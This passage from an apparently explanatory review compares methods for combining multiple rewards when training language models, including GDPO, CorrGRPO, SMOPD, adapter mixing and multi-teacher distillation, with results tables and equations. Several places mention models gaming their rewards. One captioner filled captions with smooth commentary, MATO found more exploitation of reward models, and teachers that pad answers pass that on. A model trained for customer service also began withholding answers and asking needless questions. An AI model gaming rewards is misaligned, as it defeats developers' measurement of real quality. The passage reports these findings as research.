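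Their remedy adjusts the extra rewards as little as possible so that they never favour an output with a lower main reward. The default version also gives equal extra rewards to all outputs with a perfect main reward. The table shows the effect on the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Extra rewards | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| Removed | 49.2 | 57.0 |
| Adjusted | 48.8 | 68.6 |

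The adjusted rewards kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and improved writing. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the rewards interacted. The writing gain is less certain, because the judge used in training also scored the tests. The gain was smaller when a judge from a different model family scored the same outputs.

The default rule would not suit HARPO. Every summary without a marked hallucination gets a perfect hallucination reward, so treating those summaries as equal would remove the preference for better writing among them. Ignoring small differences in length between correct answers does little harm in mathematics, but the writing reward is meant to measure differences in quality among faithful summaries.

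### Less hallucination without retraining

Training with HARPO's hallucination reward alone made Qwen3-4B a worse creative writer, but other ways of reducing hallucination need not have that effect. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged:

- Chain of Verification has the model write a draft, ask itself questions to check it, answer them, and revise the draft.
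- Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, compares the next-word predictions of an early layer with those of the final one, and favours words whose scores rise between them.
- Retrieval-augmented generation finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on programming problems, and three of the smaller ones on stories. They measured divergent creativity, meaning the variety or novelty of the output, separately from convergent creativity, meaning success at the task within its constraints. For programs, the divergent score was the share of techniques that did not appear in a set of human solutions. For stories, it was

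$$\prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word phrases}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word phrases}}.$$

Chain of Verification raised this score for stories by about 5–8% on two models and 2% on the third. DoLa lowered it by about 8% on the smallest model and 2–3% on the others. Both methods mostly moved the score for programs in the same directions but by less, except that Chain of Verification raised it by up to 12.5% on the smallest model. Retrieval made little consistent difference. However, Banerjee and colleagues tested it only on programs, and the documents it found were often a poor match for the problems. None of the methods changed convergent creativity much.

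These results are evidence against the idea that any reduction in hallucination must reduce creativity. They are weaker evidence about the size of the trade-off, because Banerjee and colleagues did not measure how much each method reduced hallucination on these tasks. The story score is also a narrow measure of creativity. It rewards stories that don't repeat phrases, so one with a stale plot can still score well.

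DoLa's effect may come from the particular layers it contrasts. Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from each layer's activity whether a program would be unusually creative, and activity in the early layers predicted this best. They then strengthened the influence of the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened that of the five least associated. This raised divergent creativity on both programs and stories without lowering convergent creativity, although they tested the stories on only one model.

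## Experiments on how to combine several rewards

A developer who scores faithfulness, fluency and length separately still has to combine the scores into a single update to the model. Some apparent conflicts between criteria come from how the scores are combined, and a different formula removes them. Most experiments on these formulas use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and calls to external tools. A few use summarisation, and none use story-writing.

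### Different wins, identical advantages

Suppose a model writes two summaries of the council notice, and each gets 0 or 1 for faithfulness and 0 or 1 for fluency. The totals are 0 and 1 if the better summary wins only on faithfulness and both get 0 for fluency, or 0 and 2 if it wins on both criteria. GRPO divides by the spread of the totals, which is twice as large in the second case, so the advantages are the same in both cases.

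| The better summary wins on | Totals | GRPO advantages | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Faithfulness and fluency | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

(The standard deviation here divides by one less than the number of outputs. Dividing by the number of outputs, as in the earlier examples, would give 1 instead of 0.71.)

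Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed the method in the last column. For each reward $k$, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, and only then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}\big(r^{(k)}\big)}{\mathrm{std}\big(r^{(k)}\big)}.$$

A final normalisation over the whole training batch keeps the size of the updates steady. Because it divides every group in the batch by the same number, a win on two criteria still counts for more than a win on one.

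GDPO does not settle a trade-off between criteria, so which criterion matters more has to be decided some other way. If one summary is faithful but clumsy and the other is fluent but false, both totals are 1 and GRPO gives both an advantage of zero. GDPO with equal weights does the same, because each summary's two normalised scores cancel. Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages for a group of three outputs that all have a total of 1, but the scores cancel exactly there too.

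In larger groups, separate normalisation can favour one quality over another because of how many outputs happen to have it. Suppose that out of eight summaries, one is faithful but clumsy, four are fluent but false, and three are neither faithful nor fluent. The first five each have a total reward of 1. After separate normalisation, the faithful one has an advantage of 1.54 and the fluent ones 0.58, because faithfulness was rarer in this group. If fluency had been the rarer quality, a fluent summary would have had the larger advantage. A quality that almost every output has also gains influence, which is why tiny differences in length outweighed mistakes in Leng and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

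### Tools, mathematics and a gate

Liu and colleagues trained two small models to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3%. The gains on the 3-billion-parameter model were smaller.

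They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example of the two summaries, this would give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, so it also preserves the difference between a single and a double win. But the model trained this way never produced the correct format in the final test, so preserving more distinctions between outputs is not enough to make training work.

In mathematics, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. In the last two rows, the length reward was gated, so that only correct answers could earn it.

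| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO recovered more than half of the accuracy that GRPO lost, but without the gate it was still less accurate than the original model. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, the two methods had about the same accuracy on this model. GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO did on every benchmark.

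Changing the weights had much less effect than adding the gate. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers hardly changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. Writing a short answer is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned to write short answers first, whatever the weight. Fluency is probably also easier than faithfulness for a modern summariser. If so, doubling the weight on faithfulness would not necessarily make the model prioritise it twice as much, and a gate such as HARPO's would be more dependable.

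### Image captions

The experiment closest to summarisation concerns detailed image captions, which have to be accurate, reasonably complete and readable. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) used three rewards. The first was the share of a caption's statements that were correct and described something a person could point to in the image. The second was the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covered. The third was a language model's rating of the prose, which counted only if the caption was between half and twice as long as the reference.

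A 3-billion-parameter model was trained and tested on three image-captioning benchmarks. DCScore measures a caption's correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well it helps answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs and tends to favour fluent ones.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
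| Rewards added, then normalised | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Each reward normalised first | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Each normalised first, no reward for prose | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Training on the ordinary sum of the three rewards made the model worse on all three benchmarks, but normalising the rewards separately led to improvements on every benchmark. The failure therefore did not come from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy, coverage and good prose.

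Some conflict between detail and readability remained. Without the reward for prose, the captions became almost twice as long, their content scores rose slightly, and their CapArena score fell by 39 points. Allowing captions up to three times the length of the reference had a similar effect. Normalisation cannot determine how much readability to give up for more detail.

The results also depended on how the reward defined a correct statement. When Ye and colleagues dropped the requirement that a statement describe something a person could point to, the CapArena score fell to −85.7. The model had learned to fill captions with smooth commentary, such as calling a picture of three stone blocks a reminder of "the enduring beauty of nature". The fault was in the reward itself, so a better formula for adding rewards would not have corrected it.

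### When one reward has a much larger scale

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, look at the same division by the standard deviation from another angle. The variance of a total, which is the square of its standard deviation, depends on how much each reward varies and on how closely the rewards move together:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k r^{(k)}\Big) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} \sigma_k \sigma_l\, \rho_{kl},$$

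where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between two rewards. A reward with a large numerical range can dominate this sum. In their example, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and a third is almost unrelated to them, but the third varies so much more that its own variance makes up 91% of the total. The size of the update then depends almost entirely on that one reward.

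CorrGRPO still sums the rewards and subtracts the group's mean, but it divides the result by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards. That sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1 for any reward that varies within the group, whatever its scale. In the example, the divisor falls from about 3.9 to 2.3, so every advantage becomes about 1.7 times as large.

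This multiplies all the advantages for a prompt by the same positive number, so it cannot change which summary of a document training favours. If the third reward dominated the ranking before, it still does. It only changes how strongly each prompt influences the model compared with the other prompts in the batch. GDPO, by contrast, can reverse the order of two summaries.

The methods also give different advantages for the original pair of summaries. CorrGRPO gives −0.5 and 0.5 whether the better summary wins on faithfulness alone or on both criteria. In the second case the two rewards are perfectly correlated, so the larger divisor cancels out the larger win. That may be reasonable if both scores reflect a single overall impression, as the paid workers' ratings in Fabbri and colleagues' study seemed to, but it is less so if a separate checker measures each quality. Neither formula takes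 into account which of these is the case.

Hu, Jing and colleagues trained models of four sizes to write code, using seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing every test and running fast. CorrGRPO beat GRPO at every size, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points when averaged over four benchmarks. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO on the three smaller models and 1.6 points better on the largest, a weaker result than in its own paper.

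They also trained agents to carry out a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% for usefulness and security combined before training, 31.4% after GRPO and 47.9% after CorrGRPO. Both rewards in this experiment were either 0 or 1, so a difference in numerical range cannot explain the gain. The new divisor also changes the overall size of the updates, and smaller updates may account for part of the benefit.

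### One teacher for each reward

Separate normalisation cannot help when every output in a group receives the same score, because there are no differences to scale. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMOPD* that this often happens with all-or-nothing rewards. Suppose a model produces four outputs for each of eight prompts. Accuracy varies within every group of four, but only one of the 32 outputs has the right format. The accuracy reward then affects the update on all eight prompts and the format reward on only one, however the developer scales the scores.

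Their remedy has two stages:

1. They train one copy of the model, the accuracy teacher, with 90% of the weight on accuracy and 10% on format. They train another copy, the format teacher, with the weights reversed.
2. A third copy, the student, writes its own outputs. At each word, both teachers supply their probabilities for what should come next, and the student learns to match the average. It also trains on the two rewards with equal weights, using GDPO.

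This is a form of on-policy distillation. The teachers give guidance at every word, whereas a reward gives one number for the whole text. The drawback of averaging the teachers is that their preferences can cancel out. If one teacher assigns nearly all its probability to continuing a summary with the vote on Mill Lane, and the other to continuing it with a quotation from Ruth Pell, the average gives each continuation a probability of about one half. Only the rewards can then train the student to favour one over the other.

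The main test again involved calling tools. The accuracy reward runs from −3 to 3, and a correct format adds 1 to the total. On API-Bank, a separate tool-use benchmark, a language model reviewed answers that did not exactly match the expected ones.

| Model size | Training | Accuracy reward | Correct format | Total | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 1.737 | 5.0% | 1.787 | 79.4% |
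| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 1.761 | 8.8% | 1.849 | 83.6% |
| 1.5 billion | Accuracy teacher | 1.779 | 1.2% | 1.791 | 80.9% |
| 1.5 billion | Format teacher | 1.771 | 97.5% | 2.746 | 80.2% |
| 1.5 billion | SMOPD student | 1.765 | 97.5% | 2.740 | 87.1% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 1.783 | 97.5% | 2.758 | 72.2% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 1.753 | 97.5% | 2.728 | 76.4% |
| 3 billion | SMOPD student | 1.763 | 97.5% | 2.738 | 77.4% |

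On the smaller model, SMOPD raised correct formatting from GDPO's 8.8% to 97.5%. But the format teacher did just as well and was slightly more accurate than the student, so a developer could have got the whole gain on this test by changing the weights, without distillation. The student's better API-Bank score is the main evidence that combining the teachers helped.

On the larger model, every method learned the format and plain GRPO had the highest total, so a conflict between accuracy and format does not explain the problem on the smaller model. That problem may not be typical of the smaller model, because Liu and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on data from the same collection, and 76% of its outputs on their benchmark had the right format. The test for the first columns had only 80 prompts, so 8.8% means seven correct outputs.

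A harder case is helpfulness against harmlessness, where a refusal can improve one score and lower the other. Here the teachers' weights were 70% and 30%. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three sets of prompts:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 4.990 | 6.006 | 5.498 |
| Helpfulness teacher | 5.153 | 5.848 | 5.500 |
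| Harmlessness teacher | 4.865 | 6.179 | 5.522 |
| Distillation without the rewards | 5.011 | 6.077 | 5.544 |
| SMOPD student | 5.099 | 6.178 | 5.639 |

The student nearly matched each teacher on that teacher's speciality, so much of the apparent trade-off between the two teachers was avoidable. With distillation alone, the student was about halfway between them on helpfulness and slightly better than halfway on harmlessness, so it needed the rewards to improve further.

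SMOPD had little or no advantage over single-run methods on two 3-billion-parameter models. It averaged 5.669 on one model, against 5.650 for a refinement of GDPO that filters out outputs on which the rewards disagree sharply, and 5.590 against 5.605 on the other. SMOPD also needs three training runs instead of one. All these scores came from the reward models used in training, so people might not notice the differences.

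### Letting the user set the weights

Better ways of combining rewards can move a model closer to the Pareto front, but someone still has to choose a point on it. One option is to train a model that takes the reward weights as an input, so that each user can choose a different balance. Researchers have tested this idea on summaries more often than they have tested the methods above.

An early version, by Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trains a separate copy of a model on each reward and then averages the copies' parameters:

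$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2.$$

A user can raise $\lambda$ to get more of the first quality without any new training. Averaging the parameters usually works because copies that start from the same trained model tend to stay close enough to each other, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

Rame and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model on news articles and Reddit posts, using one reward for completeness and one for faithfulness (which they call "factuality"). The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists' scores. To compare whole fronts, they measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news, the averaged models scored 0.367 and a set of models trained separately for different weights scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176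 and 1.186. Two training runs therefore produced almost the same choice of summaries as a set that required more training.

In *CLP* (Conditional Language Policy), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) trained the parts for each reward together, under many different weightings of the rewards, instead of averaging them afterwards. They tested this on two summarisation datasets. With rewards for entailment and for word overlap with a reference summary, it produced a better trade-off front than rewarded soups.

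The weights can also go into the prompt as text, as in "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this method MO-ODPO. The software adds random weights to every training prompt, and the model writes two responses. Each reward model scores both, the software combines the scores using those weights, and the model learns to prefer the response with the higher combined score.

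On Reddit posts, the rewards were entailment and a summary-quality score, which again favoured summaries of different lengths. Across 11 settings of the reward weights, MO-ODPO produced a better Pareto front than rewarded soups and two other methods that put the desired balance in the prompt. Averaging the parameters of two models, each trained on one reward with the same algorithm, gave a wider range of summaries but worse compromises in the middle, because each model did badly on the reward it had not been trained on. A separate language model also preferred MO-ODPO's outputs, though by a smaller margin for summaries than for chat.

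How often the model saw each balance of rewards in training affected the results. When most of the random weights were near equal, the summaries were much the same whatever balance the user asked for. In chat, when most of the weights were extreme, the model could be helpful or harmless but could not combine the two. Gupta and colleagues conclude that weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

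A newer method, LambdaMix, gives the user a wider range. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, leave the original parameters $W_0$ fixed and train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each reward:

$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \lambda_1 \Delta_1 + \lambda_2 \Delta_2.$$

During training, the same $\lambda$ sets both the mixture of adapters that generates the outputs and the weights on the rewards. On a 9-billion-parameter model, moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed the average helpfulness score by 1.93 points and the harmlessness score by 1.98. When the weights were given in the prompt instead, the scores changed by only 0.30 and 0.38. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only the mixture or only the reward weights during training, both scores changed by less than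 0.2.

A 27-billion-parameter model showed a clear trade-off when it had to solve mathematics problems while obeying instructions about format, length or wording. As the weight on mathematics rose from 0 to 1, accuracy climbed from 47.0% to 95.3%, while compliance with the instructions fell from 97.8% to 74.5%. None of the 11 settings was better than another on both measures, so together they formed a Pareto front.

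These experiments also tested GDPO's separate normalisation on new tasks. It improved the overall front for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, and for two of the four on mathematics. In a third task, two models rewrote online comments to remove clues to the writer's age or job while keeping as much of the wording as possible. Normalisation made the front worse for both models on this task, which is the closest of the three to summarisation. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that when two rewards already share a scale, normalising them separately can upset an adequate balance between them.

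The weight on a reward controls the average score over many outputs, not the score of each output. For a user's question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, but 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with none. A smooth Pareto front also does not show whether the texts are good. *MATO* (2026), which varied the balance between helpfulness and humour, found that training produced smooth fronts but also made models more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models.

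The user's choice is also limited, because the developer still picks the criteria, the reward models and the default setting. *MaxIM* (2026), for example, trains a model to keep a running summary during a long task, using one reward for sufficiency (keeping what later steps need) and another for consistency. It puts the two rewards on a common scale, then gives consistency the smaller weight so that it does not dominate. That may suit a model taking notes for itself, but a newspaper reader might well want consistency to have the larger weight.

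Choosing the weights is most useful for tasks like the Aldermere newsletter item, where two editors could make the same request but want different balances of accuracy and colour. Rame and colleagues argue that letting people choose after training is fairer and more transparent than leaving the trade-off to engineers. But an editor who lowers the weight on faithfulness also decides for readers who never see the setting, so a developer may want to enforce a minimum standard of faithfulness whatever weights the editor chooses.

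## Laboratory reports: separate specialists distilled into one model

Several laboratories that released models in 2026 avoided combining most of their rewards. They trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or conversation, with a reward designed for that domain, and then distilled all the specialists into one model. This last step is usually called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. SMOPD uses one teacher for each reward, whereas the laboratories mostly use one for each kind of task. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models made this way.

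If a laboratory trained separate specialists for summaries and stories, it would not have to decide how much good storytelling makes up for one hallucination. It would still have to fit both specialists into one set of parameters.

### How several teachers train one student

The details vary, but the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory trains a general model and makes several copies of it.
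2. Each copy trains further on its own domain, usually by reinforcement learning with that domain's reward. These specialists become the teachers.
3. The student, which is often the general model from step 1, receives prompts from every domain and writes its own outputs.
4. Software routes each output to the teacher for that prompt's domain. As in SMOPD, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word of the student's text, and the student learns to match them.

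The student writes the outputs because it will have to continue from its own words when people use it. If it only imitated the teachers' texts, it would not learn how a teacher would continue after one of the student's mistakes.

The loss at each position is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also used in the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Here it is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over possible next words, weighted by $p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for a word and $q$ is the teacher's. Suppose the student is summarising the council notice and has written "The council will meet on". It gives "Tuesday" a probability of 60% and "Wednesday" 40%, while the teacher gives them 99% and 1%. The loss is about 1.18, and it would be zero if their probabilities matched.

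*Motif 3* (2026), a report on a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies, describes a version that takes less compute and uses only the word the student generated. The advantage of that word is $\log(q/p)$, which is 0.50 for "Tuesday" and −3.69 for "Wednesday". Its average over the words the student generates is −1.18, so this version gives the same signal on average but with more noise.

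Motif used none of the domain rewards at this stage. They are unnecessary because a well-trained teacher already reflects its reward. If reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ has fully succeeded, teacher $k$ has multiplied each output's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r_k$ is its reward. Putting this into the divergence between the student $\pi$ and the teacher gives

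$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \log Z_k(x).$$

Here $Z_k(x)$ is the number that makes the teacher's probabilities add up to 1, so the last term does not depend on the student. Matching the teacher is therefore equivalent to maximising the teacher's original reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The equivalence is only approximate for real teachers, because their training stops before the optimum and some train with little or no penalty.

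The equation also shows that if a teacher has learned to exploit its reward, for example by padding its answers, the student will learn to do the same.

### How the laboratories divide the work

Motif trained seven specialists: agentic tool use, professional work, software engineering, long documents and abstention, mathematics, code and science, and chat. The software-engineering specialist learned by imitating successful solutions, and the other six by reinforcement learning. Motif decided against training one model on all the rewards at once because some checks take much longer than others and some rewards vary much more. It also says that "mixing unrelated reward surfaces couples otherwise distinct failure modes". These reasons are sensible, but Motif does not report an experiment that tests them.

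The specialists' rewards differ greatly. The long-document specialist receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward for declining would make no sense for a story. With separate specialists, nobody has to put these scores on the same scale as a reward for good prose.

Even when each domain has its own specialist, a single reward may not suit every task in that domain. The chat specialist's reward for Korean conversations is zero if a response breaks any rule on a checklist, and otherwise depends on length. A response of under 256 tokens earns 0.5, while one of 512 to 1,023 tokens earns 1.5. A good two-sentence summary of the council notice would therefore earn a third as much as a 600-token version.

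*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the video company Kuaishou. It has five specialists, for software engineering, general tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. The report warns of a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. This warning applies to merging the specialists' parameters and to fine-tuning one model on several domains in sequence, so it is not evidence against joint reinforcement learning.

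Kuaishou also found that distillation becomes unstable on long outputs. As the student's text grows, it can drift from anything the teacher would have written, and the teacher's probabilities then become a poor guide. Kuaishou therefore gives less weight to positions where the two models' most likely next words differ, and ignores the rest of the output if the disagreement persists. Long stories might need a similar safeguard.

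Nvidia has used distillation alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it added specialists to avoid relying only on successive stages of reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia reports that some of Super's benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell. A second stage limits how strongly a teacher can discourage a word, so that the advantage cannot drop below about −0.22. Without the limit, "Wednesday" in the example above would have an advantage of −3.69. Lightning, the other model in the report, had no distillation stage.

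DeepSeek-V4's specialists cover areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the finished model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing quality 77.5% of the time in DeepSeek's own comparisons of creative writing in Chinese. On the hardest prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 beat it by 52.0% to 45.9%. Distillation is evidently compatible with good creative writing, but the models differ in too many ways for these results to show whether it helped.

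Neither Motif 3 nor KAT-Coder-V2.5 has a specialist just for summaries or fiction. The closest is Motif 3's professional-work specialist, which produces written reports, spreadsheets and slides. A language model compares each document with a reference, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

### Summaries and conversation in one specialist

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detail on rewards for summaries. Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection, has only two specialists. The agentic expert learned mathematics, programming, web search and professional work. The alignment expert learned safety, instruction following, faithfulness to documents and conversation, each with its own reward. Three of its rewards are relevant to summaries and open-ended writing:

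| Type of request | Examples | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers based on documents | Summaries, fact-finding, lists of pros and cons | One judge checks that the documents support every claim, and another checks that the answer covers the whole request. |
| Tasks with many conditions | Writing, editing, summarising, planning | The answer earns 1 if it passes every item on a checklist and 0 otherwise. |
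| Open-ended conversation | General knowledge, advice | A generative reward model compares the answer with a fixed alternative, and a length penalty reduces the score. |

The checklists average about 22 items, so the second reward is strict. An answer with an independent 95% chance of passing each item would pass all 22 only about 32% of the time. Even so, Reflection found that this reward produced more fully successful answers than averaging the items did.

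The nine attributes in the reward model for conversation include correctness, coverage, focus and tone, but not originality. Beam's training therefore rewards faithful summaries but has no comparable reward for inventive stories.

Reflection also had people rate new outputs every two weeks. Coverage had the most influence on their overall preferences when the model was weak, but focus became more important as the model improved. Weights fixed at the start would have become outdated, even for this one type of task.

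The alignment expert shows that one model can learn from all these rewards together, but also that habits can spread between tasks. It was trained partly on customer service, where it needed to ask follow-up questions, and it then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection kept customer service in the same specialist but added penalties for unnecessary content and for withholding an answer, and the habit became less common.

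### One request, two teachers

Routing by domain does not obviously help with the Aldermere newsletter item, which has to be both accurate and lively. Supervision by a summarisation specialist might make the item dull, and a fiction specialist might encourage Ruth Pell's quotation.

Beam's method includes one possible answer, which is to let both teachers supervise the same kind of request. For document-based answers and instruction following, each expert has a 50% chance of supervising any given output. The average loss at each position is then lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities:

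$$p \propto \sqrt{q_1\,q_2}.$$

Suppose one teacher gives a 50% probability to continuing with Ruth Pell's quotation and the other gives it 1%. The student's best probability is about 9%, well below the ordinary average of 25.5%. Mixing teachers this way works a little like a gate, because a continuation to which either teacher gives a very low probability remains fairly rare. But the developer still has to choose the proportions, and Beam's two experts were not trained to represent faithfulness and liveliness.

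The mixture worked well on the skills that Reflection tested. On a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, the agentic expert scored 66.3, the alignment expert 78.0 and the merged model 78.7. The comparison with its teachers included no benchmark for summaries or stories.

Reflection also looked for what it calls "split-braining", in which the merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. The model still reasoned well when researchers put hard problems into conversational prompts. However, models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. A similar weakness could affect a model distilled from separate summary and story specialists if a short phrase such as "keep it factual" were the only sign of which standard applied.

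### How much of the specialists' skill survives

Liang and colleagues, most of whom work at Kuaishou, measured how much the specialists' skills deteriorate in a merger. They started from a 35-billion-parameter model and trained six specialists, for instruction following, visual perception, agentic business tasks, business understanding, general reasoning and domain reasoning. Their main measure is the share of the specialists' average gain that the merged model keeps:

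$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{merged model} - \text{starting model}}{\text{specialists} - \text{starting model}}.$$

| Model | Average score | Recovery | Agentic business tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% | 72.90 |
| Average of all the models' parameters | 70.96 | 24.1% | 71.94 |
| Basic distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% | 69.26 |
| Best earlier method | 72.95 | 79.8% | 73.49 |
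| New recipe, first stage | 73.36 | 91.3% | 74.38 |
| New recipe, both stages | 73.57 | 97.0% | 74.30 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 73.67 | 100% | 74.56 |

Basic distillation left the model worse at agentic tasks than it had been at the start, even though one of its teachers specialised in them. The recovery percentages make the other differences look larger than they are. The specialists' full gain was only 3.57 points on the average score, so the gap between 30.0% and 97.0% recovery is 2.4 points.

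The first stage of the recipe makes four main changes to basic distillation:

- The student starts from the average of the original model's and the specialists' parameters, which brings its probabilities closer to the teachers'. Starting from the original model instead lowered recovery from 91.3% to 71.4%.
- Training concentrates on prompts that the specialist handled better than the original model. Random prompts lowered recovery to 77.4%, probably because student and teacher already agreed on most of them.
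- Every teacher has equal weight. Averaging the loss over all words instead lowered recovery to 60.7%.
- A frozen copy of the student's starting point serves as an extra teacher, to keep the student from losing skills it already has. Without this copy, recovery was 60.8%.

The third change would be particularly important for a model that writes both summaries and stories. If the loss is an average over all words, a 1,000-word story counts 20 times as much as a 50-word summary, so the story teacher would dominate training without anyone having decided that stories matter more. Extra weight does not necessarily help a task. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, agentic tasks had the largest share of the words, but performance on them still got worse.

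After the first stage, general reasoning was still at 96.9% of the reasoning specialist's score. The second stage averaged that specialist into the student again and trained for ten more updates, which raised the figure to 99.6%. Business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by a little under a point, so a mild see-saw effect remained.

The poor result for basic distillation may not be typical. In a second experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter model and five specialists in areas such as medicine and law, basic distillation recovered 71.0% of the gain and the full recipe recovered 97.5%. Liang and colleagues argue that merging is hardest when extensive fine-tuning has moved the specialists far from their starting model.

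Specialists trained only by reinforcement learning tend to stay closer, and merging them can be much easier. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist without further training. For each layer, they calculated the parameters that best reproduced each specialist's output on the text that specialist had written. The merged model averaged 61.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the coding specialist. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on different subjects changes a model's parameters in almost perpendicular directions. Neither merging study included a specialist in summaries or stories.

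### Would one joint run do as well?

The spread of this method shows that laboratories find separate rewards practical. Reflection points out that it could train and evaluate each expert independently, which is useful whether or not the rewards conflict. Showing that joint training fails would require a well-tuned joint run with the same data and computing budget. Liang and colleagues do not include one, because all the methods they compare start from the same six specialists. Yang and colleagues list reinforcement learning on several domains as an alternative, but compare their model only with the original model, the two specialists and other ways of merging.

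Some evidence also favours joint training. CGPO trained one model on five tasks with separate checks and no specialists. Motif's six reinforcement-learning runs covered 13 types of task in total, so some of its specialists learned several types together.

Beam's agentic expert, the largest example, learned mathematics, programming, web search and office work in a single run. For about a quarter of that run, it trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software-engineering scores held steady. When it then trained only on software engineering, its science and coding scores did not fall. Its score on a web-browsing benchmark rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any browsing tasks. These tasks are easier to combine than summarising and story-writing, though, because nearly all of them reward a correct result and none rewards making things up.

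## Released models: errors in summaries and weaker prose

Users of a released model see its output but not the rewards used to train it. If the model adds facts to summaries or writes clumsy prose, conflicting rewards are one possible cause. Others include poor training data, too little work on writing, and the system prompt (the instructions a product adds to every conversation). In a few cases, developers or outside testers have published enough detail to narrow down the cause.

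### A leaderboard of hallucinated summaries

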